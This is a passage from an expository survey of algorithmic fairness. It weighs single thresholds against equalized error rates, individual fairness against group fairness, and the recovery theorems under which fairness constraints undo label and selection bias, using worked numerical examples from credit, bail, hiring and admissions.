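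Corbett-Davies and colleagues add a legal argument. With a separate threshold for each race, a court might release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, because the rule classifies people by race. Even so, the researchers consider it "ultimately unclear what course of action is best" and suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect better data, detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with supervision in the community.

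### Infra-marginality

A single threshold produced such different false positive rates because a group's rate depends on how many of its members are at every level of risk, including levels far from the threshold. A group with more high-risk people will usually also have more high-risk people who turn out to be negative. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the threshold concerns the person right at the margin, while error rates describe people well inside it.

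The 2023 edition of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* illustrates this with diabetes screening. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. A clinic that followed published advice to screen anyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of both groups, it would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be screened when their risk was too low to justify it. Equalizing the false positive rates would do the same kind of harm.

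The accompanying theorem is that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each patient equalizes either screening rates or false positive rates. "Almost every" is meant technically here. Exceptions require the distributions to line up exactly, and a slight change in either one would remove the exception. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how large the gaps are. The diabetes example is unusually favourable to a single threshold, because the patient receives both the benefit and the inconvenience of the test. In lending or bail, some of the harm falls on other people.

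A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard only if the risk estimates are accurate for each group. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model that leaves out race underestimates their risk. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then becomes an actual threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS leaves out sex, and among people with a score of seven in Broward County, about 55% of women reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Applying the same standard to everyone may therefore require a model that uses race or sex, which the law sometimes forbids.

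Someone could also manipulate the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The official sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only black defendants. Comparing false positive rates would expose the scheme, because the rate for white defendants would be zero. The researchers themselves propose inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

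Critics of equalized odds and Hardt and colleagues both want more accurate predictors. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of how far a classifier departs from single-threshold fairness, and proves that more accurate classifiers depart from it less, within a margin. The two sides disagree on whether a decision maker should accept unequal error rates until prediction improves.

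### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person receives a biased coin at random, labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label but not the room, and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No other predictor would be expected to do as well.

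Hedden then supposes that the coins fall out as follows, with heads as the positive outcome.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

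The predictor does better in Room A because the coins there are easier to predict. To satisfy equalized odds, it would have to ignore some of the information in Room A's labels, which would raise its error rate there from 20% to at least 40% without benefiting Room B. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. He rejects eight other statistical standards, including statistical parity and predictive parity, on the same grounds and keeps only calibration within groups.

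A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that the coin predictor needs data on only one person's coin. Most machine learning predicts what someone will do from the records of similar people. The reply argues that Hedden's example therefore doesn't apply to most machine learning, and that whether such systems must meet the standards he rejects is still an open question.

Hedden's paper partly answers this. He replaces the coins with any behaviour, such as repaying a loan, predicted by any algorithm whose risk scores are accurate probabilities, and again assigns people to rooms at random. Such an algorithm could have learned from other people's records. But the rooms are still very unlike races or sexes. Hedden himself says that room membership has no history of oppression and doesn't influence anyone's features or behaviour. Also, if thousands of people were randomly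 assigned to each room, the error rates would almost always be nearly equal. A large gap between two real groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance, and unfairness is one possibility.

Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates as a possible sign of unfairness, since the predictor may balance the two errors differently for each group. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B, so this test would wrongly suggest unfairness. Hedden's argument is also limited to predictions, and he allows that a decision maker might reasonably respond to injustice elsewhere in society by using different risk thresholds for different groups. Post-processing does something similar, but Hedden gives no reason to choose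 the thresholds that equalize error rates.

### Levelling down

Another objection is that equalizing error rates can harm some people without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. Its designers can lower the threshold for flagging black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If the miss rates still differ when the designers decide that any more false alarms would be too many, they can close the gap by flagging fewer white patients. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no black patient benefits.

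Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. They also use the term when a method lowers one group's results while raising the other's, if the losses do nothing to produce the gains. They trace the problem to designers choosing the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, using thresholds of 0.6 for Group A and 0.4 for Group B makes Group A worse off but lowers accuracy by only one point. To equalize acceptance rates without changing Group A's threshold, the bank would have to lower Group B's to 0.3, which would reduce accuracy by four points in Group B and two points overall.

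To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers ran example code from the guides to two popular software packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they predicted outcomes in a standard census dataset and equalized acceptance rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the method improved the rate for the group that had been behind and worsened it for the group that had been ahead. The IBM method did the same on German credit data. The Fairlearn method builds the constraint into training and the IBM method reweights the data beforehand, so levelling down also happens without post-processing. The researchers also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. Developers can easily miss such losses because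 they usually report only the gap between groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A designer sets a minimum for the rate that matters, such as the share of future cancers that the system catches, and every group must reach it. Suppose 1,000 white patients and 1,000 black patients will develop cancer, and the system catches 900 of the white patients' cases and 700 of the black patients'. Catching 800 in each group would satisfy equal true positive rates, but the total would still be 1,600. A minimum of 85% would require catching 850 cases among black patients and would give no reason to catch fewer than 900 among white patients, for a total of 1,750.

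A gap of five points remains, and someone has to choose the 85% minimum. The additional 150 diagnoses also come with more false alarms. Minimum rates can therefore reduce accuracy more than equal rates do, so a critic who objects to equal error rates because they reduce accuracy may like minimum rates even less. Minimum rates are also harder to apply when places are scarce. A hospital can order more scans, but a college with a fixed number of places can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another.

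Mittelstadt and colleagues consider comparisons of error rates a useful warning that a system may be harming groups differently, and they want to keep them. But they object to using equal error rates as the rule for deciding which model to deploy.

### Biased labels and other goods

The case for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are correct. If they come from biased labels, a single threshold can hold the two groups to different standards. Suppose that police record 90% of the violent crimes that people in Group B commit but only 60% of those in Group A, and that a court detains anyone with a recorded risk of at least 20%. The court would then detain people in Group B at a true risk of about 22%, but people in Group A only at about 33%. Holding both groups to the same standard would require separate thresholds on the recorded risk. The estimated loss from imposing fairness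 would be unreliable too, because it relies on the same records to identify mistakes.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing in minority neighbourhoods may distort arrest data. They used arrests for violent crime because these appear to be less affected, citing evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matches reports from victims and from offenders themselves. This reasonably defends the Broward estimates, but it would not help with drug offences or with lending data that omit refused applicants. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concedes that the problem has no easy solution, and argues that equal error rates do not generally solve it. Whether they do depends on the kind of bias, which Blum and Stangl's recovery theorems address.

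Accuracy is also not the only thing that matters. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* discusses various moral reasons to object to differences between groups, and a count of mistakes leaves out most of them. The Broward study measures "immediate utility", which covers the crimes that detention prevents and the cost of detention, and it assumes that cost is the same for every defendant. If detaining a black defendant does more harm to society than detaining a white one, separate thresholds for each group may be the best policy even when the risk estimates are correct. The study also suggests that lending preferentially to minorities might lead to a more productive distribution of wealth in the long run. Its calculation holds the risk model fixed, so it also leaves out the pressure to improve predictions, which is part of Hardt and colleagues' argument.

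The critics answer that someone who values these other goods should pursue them directly. The 2023 edition of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* considers a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse student body. It proves that if the college imposed any of several popular fairness standards, including a version of equalized odds that accounts for how admission itself affects graduation, the college could almost always find another policy with better-prepared students and more diversity. The argument is strong for a college that is free to choose its policy and honest about its aims. It is weaker for a regulator that doubts a firm's aims and can see only its decisions and their outcomes, because the regulator can check error rates.

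## The case that group equality leaves individuals unfairly treated

Dwork and colleagues object to group equality because a firm can achieve it by choosing the wrong people. They give three examples that all satisfy statistical parity.

### Equal rates, wrong people

In the first example, the recruiter means no harm. Suppose one group steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the opposite. A recruiter who knows only the majority's customs therefore looks for people who studied finance. The recruiter can hire the same share of both groups and still select the weaker candidates from the first group and the stronger ones from the majority.

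In the second example, a firm maliciously picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify turning the group away in future. In a milder version, auditors check how many minority candidates a firm interviews, and the firm interviews enough to satisfy them without taking care to invite the best ones.

The third example relies on the fact that equal rates across groups do not guarantee equal rates for the subgroups within them. Suppose 1,000 people in an advertiser's audience are HIV-positive and 200 of them have AIDS. The advertiser singles out those 200, none of the other 800, and a random 20% of the people without HIV, so it has singled out 20% of each group. If it then refuses to deal with anyone it singled out, it excludes everyone with AIDS but only a fifth of the people without HIV.

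Equalized odds blocks some of these schemes. Suppose an employer has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants in each of two groups and hires 50 people from each group. If it hires only qualified people from one group and only unqualified people from the other, statistical parity holds, but the true positive rates are 50% and 0%, which violates equalized odds. However, the employer could satisfy equalized odds by hiring the 50 strongest qualified applicants from one group and the 50 weakest qualified applicants from the other, because both groups would have the same error rates. Individual fairness rules this out, because the strongest applicants in the two groups resemble each other and must have similar chances of being hired.

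### When individual fairness leads to equal acceptance rates

Dwork and colleagues prove that whether treating similar people similarly also brings the groups' acceptance rates together depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth, spread out according to how many of its members have each set of characteristics, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth must be carried to turn one pile into the other. "Distance" here is the same measure of similarity between people that individual fairness uses.

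Suppose applicants are either strong or weak, and the distance between the two types is 0.5. In Group A 70% are strong, and in Group B 40% are. To make the piles match, someone has to carry 30% of the earth a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.15. The theorem says that, when distances between people run from 0 to 1,

largest possible gap in acceptance rates under individual fairness = earthmover distance.

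The gap here can therefore be at most 15 points. A lender reaches that limit if it gives strong applicants a 75% chance of acceptance and weak ones a 25% chance, which means accepting 60% of Group A and 45% of Group B.

The gap between the groups' acceptance rates can't be larger because the transport plan pairs members of one group with members of the other. Within each pair, the chances of acceptance differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so the groups' averages differ by no more than the average distance within pairs.

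Individual fairness therefore guarantees roughly equal acceptance rates only if the groups are close. If they are far apart, a lender can treat every pair of similar people similarly and still accept far more of one group.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues do not conclude that group equality is worthless. In their main example, a lender has two advertisements, one with better terms. A minority makes up 10% of the audience. Credit scores divide the audience into two clusters, and people are very similar to others in their own cluster but very different from those in the other. Nine in ten members of the minority are in the low-scoring cluster, along with the same number of people from the majority.

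If the lender shows the better advertisement only to high scorers, it satisfies individual fairness, but only 10% of the minority see the better terms, compared with 90% of the majority. A hostile lender could show low scorers something insulting, which would drive away most of the minority but few others. Yet to satisfy both individual fairness and statistical parity, the lender would have to give everyone practically the same chance of seeing the better terms, whatever their credit score.

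Their solution, which they call fair affirmative action, requires statistical parity and keeps the similarity condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. The first step matches each minority member with a mix of majority members. Together, the mixes must cover the whole majority evenly, similar minority members must get similar mixes, and the average distance between people and their matches must be as small as possible. The second step finds the best individually fair treatment of the majority, taking into account the minority members matched to them. Each minority member then gets the average treatment of their matches.

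The following results are for an audience of 10,000 and a lender that still shows the better terms to high scorers in the majority.

| | People | Chance of better terms, individual fairness alone | Chance of better terms, fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, low score | 900 | 0% | 89% |
| Minority, high score | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority, low score | 900 | 0% | 0% |
| Majority, high score | 8,100 | 100% | 100% |
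| Whole minority | 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| Whole majority | 9,000 | 90% | 90% |

The scheme matches high scorers in the minority with high scorers in the majority, which prevents the lender from deliberately choosing the wrong members of the minority. But a low scorer in the majority has no chance of the better terms, while someone in the minority with almost the same score has an 89% chance. Dwork and colleagues regard such differences as part of what preferential treatment means. They prove that the violation of individual fairness is on average no larger than the distance between people and their matches, but this bound allows large violations when the groups are this far apart.

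They also suggest adjusting the measure of similarity, as some colleges do when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. A strong student from a disadvantaged group would then count as similar to a strong student from outside that group, even if their raw scores differed. The justification is that unequal access to resources may have left some disadvantaged students' potential undeveloped.

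### Race and sex together

A classifier can also be unfair to part of a group while satisfying two group standards at once. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two races and two sexes. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 250 in each combination of race and sex, and half of each 250 would repay. The bank accepts every black man and every white woman, and refuses everyone else.

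| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures are the same for people who would repay and for people who would default. The bank therefore satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds for race and sex separately, but a black woman who would repay has no chance of a loan.

This bank's decisions are no better than coin flips, so the example shows only what the standards allow. Kearns and colleagues report that ordinary machine learning methods produce similar violations on real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by the same researchers found that common fairness methods, including post-processing, often meet the standard for each attribute separately but substantially violate it for combinations of attributes.

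The bank could treat the four combinations as four groups and equalize their error rates. This gets harder with more attributes, since 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that even checking a classifier against a large family of subgroups can be computationally intractable in the worst case, though standard learning algorithms can often do it in practice. In their method, one algorithm trains a classifier while another searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unequally. They tested it on data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, and got roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups without making the classifier useless.

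Requiring equal error rates for every conceivable subgroup is unworkable, because any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the subgroup of people it misclassifies. Someone therefore still has to decide which subgroups matter, and people outside them have no protection beyond the averages.

### Using group membership, openly or not

The bank has to know each applicant's group when it decides, to apply that group's threshold or lottery, and two applicants with the same score can get different answers purely because of their race or sex. Benítez-Peña and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable if a model's predictions differ between groups and the designer wants to equalize them afterwards.

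Some designers try to avoid the problem by using race or sex during training but not as an input to the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that this can harm members of the group it is meant to help. Without sex as an input, the model can raise women's acceptance rate only by favouring features that women tend to have.

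The first simulation had 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had hired purely on work experience, and men had about 11 years on average while women had about 5. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A method of this kind nearly equalized the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and several long-haired men with little experience were hired when they otherwise would not have been.

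The researchers then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers introduced discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The fairness method changed 43 applicants in the test data from accepted to rejected, including 5 women whose other characteristics resembled those of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, and so could discourage women from entering the fields where they are rare.

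Lipton and colleagues argue that separate thresholds for each group are better than the group-blind method. The university admits the strongest candidates in each group first, and it can admit more women without rejecting any it would have admitted anyway. In the admissions data, women's acceptance rate was 71% of men's with no correction. The group-blind method could raise that ratio to 78% at most, while separate thresholds could raise it to about 100% and lose less than one additional percentage point of accuracy. If the other features completely reveal sex, a group-blind method can make exactly the same decisions as separate thresholds while appearing to ignore sex.

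The discrimination in the admissions data was artificial, and the researchers say their results don't directly apply to standards such as equal opportunity. Their comparison still weakens the individual's complaint about separate thresholds. If a university is going to equalize acceptance rates anyway, hiding sex from the model moves some of the unfairness onto women who don't fit the usual pattern.

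American law has its own versions of the two complaints. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, whether open or by proxy, while disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) links individual unfairness with the first and group fairness with the second. The match is imperfect, partly because lawyers debate whether every use of race or sex in a model counts as disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a fire department had committed disparate treatment when it refused to promote white firefighters to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit. An executive order of April 23, 2025 told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule to eliminate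 this liability from its regulations, and in June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, which these actions do not repeal. An employer therefore risks a disparate treatment claim if it sets thresholds by race, and may still face a private lawsuit if it ignores unequal results.

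### Beliefs about the causes of difference

Wu and colleagues describe a common complaint that any group standard works like affirmative action. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that the underlying disagreement is about why groups differ. People who blame unjust social structures can express that belief through either a group or an individual standard, and so can people who think the differences come from free choices.

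| Belief about the cause | Matching individual standard | Matching group standard |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's records as they stand | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjust records for group disadvantage, then compare | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that disadvantage lowers Group A applicants' SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It could treat a Group A applicant with 1,500 points as similar to a Group B applicant with 1,600, or it could equalize acceptance rates. Under either policy, a Group B applicant may lose a place to someone with a lower score. Binns argues that this applicant disagrees with the college about disadvantage and has no separate complaint about individual fairness. Binns thinks the same belief about disadvantage could justify equal error rates.

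By the earthmover theorem, this reply guarantees that the two standards agree only if disadvantage explains the whole gap between the groups. If the two groups' scores have the same spread and Group A's average is 100 points lower, adding 100 points to Group A's scores makes the groups identical, and any individually fair rule will accept them at the same rate. If disadvantage explains only 40 of the 100 points, a gap of 60 remains after the adjustment and the two standards can conflict again. Binns acknowledges that it is difficult, both empirically and politically, to establish how much of a gap comes from circumstances. An average adjustment also gives 100 points to applicants from Group A who faced no particular disadvantage.

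Binns also questions how far "individual fairness" treats people as individuals. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, even if they differ in other ways. Someone who believes that each person should be judged on their own circumstances would object to that too, and might conclude that a college should not use machine learning for admissions at all.

The reply is strongest against the complaint of an applicant who lost a place to someone with a lower score. It is weaker against the examples at the start of this section, because deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group is unfair whatever caused the differences between groups, and so is refusing every black woman while accepting every black man.

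### Bias in the measure of similarity

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness can't serve as the definition of fairness. A college that rejects everyone treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can still complain. That college also satisfies equalized odds, so the objection doesn't favor equalized odds over individual fairness.

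A deeper problem is that the principle of treating similar people similarly does not determine which similarity measure to use. Fleisher describes two universities that both take race into account. One has learned to prefer white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes black graduates less successful. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university could write down a similarity measure under which it follows the principle, so preferring the second university's measure requires a separate moral judgment.

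In some cases there may be no accurate measure of how alike two people are. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, which improves her application, but the committee still can't choose. If "can't choose" means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the retake. That is impossible, because the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal. Fleisher thinks that group standards avoid this difficulty because they don't require measuring how alike two people are. However, equalized odds still requires someone to decide what counts as a positive outcome, and for a college that decision can involve the same competing values.

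Researchers have tried to learn the measure by asking people to judge how similar pairs of applicants are. Averaging many answers reduces random error but not shared bias. Suppose two applicants from different groups are equally good, so the correct distance between them is zero, but a shared bias leads judges to put it at 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 independent judges, the standard error of the average falls to 0.01, but the bias of 0.1 remains. A classifier could then give every good applicant from one group a chance of acceptance ten percentage points lower than an equally good applicant from the other, and still pass the test of individual fairness.

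Fleisher recommends using individual and group standards together, partly because group statistics can reveal biases that are hard to see in any single comparison between individuals. In this example, comparing true positive rates would reveal the ten-point gap, unless the same prejudice had also affected the labels used to identify good applicants.

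## The case that fairness constraints repair biased data

When prejudice has affected the recorded labels, a classifier can look less accurate while making better decisions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 job applicants from Group B are qualified, but the records wrongly list half of those 500 as unqualified. Judged against the records, an employer who selects exactly the 500 qualified applicants makes 250 mistakes, and so does an employer who rejects everyone. Both score 75%, although the first is actually right about every applicant and the second about only half. If slightly more than half of the qualified applicants were mislabelled, rejecting everyone would look more accurate.

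A third group of researchers therefore argues that some of the loss in accuracy the critics measure comes from errors in the labels, and that a fairness constraint can sometimes help a learning algorithm recover the classifier it would have found with correct data.

### Two beliefs about recorded data

Friedler and colleagues divide decision-making into three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision maker would like to judge, such as an applicant's knowledge of a job. The observed space contains the available measurements, such as years of experience, and the decision space contains the possible outcomes. The data have structural bias if the measurements distort differences between groups much more than differences within each group. As an example, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American students, which makes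 the scores a doubtful measure of those students' ability.

Nobody can observe the construct space, so a decision maker must make assumptions about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposed worldviews. "What you see is what you get" is the belief that measurements closely match the underlying qualities. "We're all equal" is the belief that those qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the second belief to sentencing, where a gap in arrest rates would hardly justify longer sentences for one group if both groups actually reoffend at the same rate.

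People who accept that groups differ can also adopt "we're all equal" as a moral rule if they think the difference is outside individuals' control and should not count.

Friedler and colleagues prove that if the measurements are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair. If the groups are actually equal, giving them equal outcomes avoids discrimination, however distorted the measurements are. Each method fails when its assumption, or worldview, is wrong, and both can fail when the groups really differ but the records exaggerate the difference. Suppose 60% of Group A and 50% of Group B are qualified, but the records show 60% and 30%. An employer who trusts the records accepts too few people from Group B, while one who accepts 60% of each group accepts too many.

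### One set of classifiers, two sets of labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether the trade-off between fairness and accuracy would persist with correct labels. They needed data with both recorded and true labels, so they simulated some. For one set of tests, they generated all the data, with true labels that did not depend on group membership. For another, they took the COMPAS data, treated the rearrest records as the true labels, and added errors that depended on the protected attribute. Because base rates differ in the COMPAS data, they also made a version with people removed until the rates matched.

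They trained an ordinary model on the biased labels, along with three models designed to bring acceptance rates closer together. The first had a penalty for unequal acceptance rates in the training data. The second used reweighted training data. The third, a semi-supervised model, applied the penalty to a separate pool of people without labels. The researchers measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates, and accuracy as an F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms. They repeated each test ten times.

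The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels, as earlier studies had found. But the same fairer models were more accurate than the ordinary one on the true labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added label bias.

The result depended on equal base rates. Wick and colleagues varied the label bias from none to 50% on the COMPAS data with the original base rates. When the bias was low, the fairness methods reduced accuracy even on the true labels. They helped only when the label bias was large enough to outweigh the real difference between the groups.

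The researchers admit that assuming a fair truth and then finding that fairness improves accuracy "even appears to beg the question". They reply that a classifier that decides at random is also fair, so the improvement was not guaranteed. This is a reasonable reply, but the simulation only shows what happens if the bias takes the form they built in, not whether the real COMPAS labels are biased in that way.

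Selection bias was harder to correct. With label bias fixed at 20%, Wick and colleagues made positives increasingly rare among the protected group's training records. The ordinary model became unfair to the protected group, while the two fair models that relied only on the training data overcompensated and became unfair to everyone else. Only the semi-supervised model kept acceptance rates nearly equal, because its unlabelled data did not have the selection bias.

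All these tests used statistical parity. Wick and colleagues warn that label bias makes standards based on error rates, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds, harder to trust, because those standards rely on the labels.

### Blum and Stangl's model of bias

Blum and Stangl asked which fairness constraints, including those based on error rates, would provably undo a given kind of bias. In their model, a share r of the population belongs to Group B, the disadvantaged group. Each group has its own best possible classifier, and both classifiers accept the same share of their group. Each person's true label differs from the best prediction with probability η, the noise rate, which is below one half and the same for everyone. The noise is unrelated to bias and represents ordinary unpredictability, such as a promising borrower losing a job.

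Under these assumptions, the two groups have equal base rates, and the best classifier is fair before bias enters the data, with equal acceptance and error rates across groups. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they defend the assumption for others, citing evidence that groups with very different arrest rates for some crimes commit those crimes at similar rates.

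Bias then affects Group B's data in two ways. Under-representation bias removes some of the positives, keeping each with probability β. Labelling bias records each remaining positive as a negative with probability ν. A hiring manager who underrates good résumés from Group B would produce labelling bias. Group A's data stay correct. The learning algorithm has unlimited data and chooses, among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint on the biased data, the one that makes the fewest mistakes as judged by the recorded labels.

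Suppose there are 3,600 applicants, a quarter of them from Group B. The noise rate is one third, the best classifier accepts half of each group, and only a third of Group B's positives stay in the data.

| | Group A, best classifier accepts | Group A, best classifier refuses | Group B, best classifier accepts | Group B, best classifier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives before bias | 900 | 450 | 300 | 150 |
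| Negatives before bias | 450 | 900 | 150 | 300 |
| Positives in the biased data | 900 | 450 | 100 | 50 |
| Negatives in the biased data | 450 | 900 | 150 | 300 |

Among the people in Group B whom the best classifier would accept, recorded negatives now outnumber recorded positives by 150 to 100. Without a constraint, the algorithm refuses everyone in Group B, because doing so makes 150 recorded mistakes in the group, while the best classifier makes 200. On the original 900 people, however, refusing everyone makes 450 mistakes and the best classifier makes 300.

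Equal opportunity prevents the algorithm from refusing everyone in Group B. Doing so would make that group's true positive rate zero, so the algorithm would have to refuse everyone in Group A as well. Compared with the best classifier, this would remove 50 recorded mistakes in Group B but add 450 in Group A, raising the total from 1,100 to 1,500. Accepting everyone would produce 1,800. The best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, because it accepts two thirds of the recorded positives in each group (900 of 1,350 and 100 of 150). The algorithm therefore recovers the best classifier.

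### The condition for recovery

Blum and Stangl prove that, when positives are missing, equal opportunity achieves recovery if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The first term is the number of recorded mistakes that refusing everyone would add in Group A. The second is the change in Group B, which is negative if refusing everyone looks like an improvement there. Both are shares of the people whom the best classifier would accept before bias. In the example, the condition gives

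0.75 × ⅓ + 0.25 × (⅔ × ⅓ − ⅓) ≈ 0.22,

which matches the 400 additional mistakes divided by 1,800 people.

Recovery is easiest when Group A is large and the noise is low, because the correct data on Group A then have more influence. With the noise and missing data in the example, equal opportunity works until Group B reaches 75% of the population. Above that share, the constraint does harm. If Group B made up 80%, for example, refusing everyone in both groups would produce the fewest recorded mistakes, so Group A would lose its opportunities without any benefit to Group B.

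The full theorem allows for mislabelling and for missing negatives too. With β₊ and β₋ for the probabilities that a positive and a negative from Group B stay in the data, the two conditions are

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0,

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0.

The first condition ensures that refusing everyone doesn't look best, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. If Group B is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below one third, both conditions hold for any amount of bias that leaves some correctly labelled positives and some negatives. The algorithm does not require the amount of bias as an input.

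The proof begins by showing why the best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. The bias removes or relabels positives from Group B without regard to their features, so it affects the same proportion of the positives the classifier would accept as of those it would reject. The classifier's true positive rate for Group B therefore does not change.

Another classifier that satisfies equal opportunity may, within a group, refuse some people whom the best classifier would accept and accept some whom it would refuse. The algorithm can then reduce both kinds of disagreement together while keeping the true positive rate fixed, which lowers the number of recorded mistakes. Eventually, the disagreements within each group are all refusals or all acceptances, and equal true positive rates require them to match in direction and size across groups.

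From there, the number of recorded mistakes changes at a constant rate as the departures grow. In the example, refusing half of the people whom the best classifier would accept gives 1,300 mistakes, halfway between 1,100 and 1,500. The number of mistakes is therefore lowest at one end of the range, so the only candidates are the best classifier, refusing everyone and accepting everyone. The two conditions compare the best classifier with the other two.

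### Which corrections work for which bias

Blum and Stangl also analysed equalized odds and reweighting. Reweighting gives Group B's recorded positives more weight until their ratio to negatives matches Group A's. In the example, each of the 150 remaining positives would count three times. The members of Group B whom the best classifier would accept would then count as 300 positives and 150 negatives, so the algorithm would accept them.

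| Correction | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers under the condition above | Recovers under a similar condition | Recovers under the two full conditions |
| Equalized odds | Recovers under the same condition as equal opportunity | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

Equalized odds fails when positives in Group B are mislabelled as negatives. These errors raise the best classifier's recorded false positive rate in Group B, so that classifier no longer satisfies the constraint.

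Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other. Suppose there is no noise and Group B has 300 positives and 900 negatives, the same proportions as Group A. If two thirds of the negatives are missing from the data and half of the positives are recorded as negatives, the data contain 150 positives and 450 negatives. The proportions still match Group A's, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people in Group B whom the best classifier would accept are now labelled negative, and with slightly more mislabelling the algorithm would reject everyone in the group.

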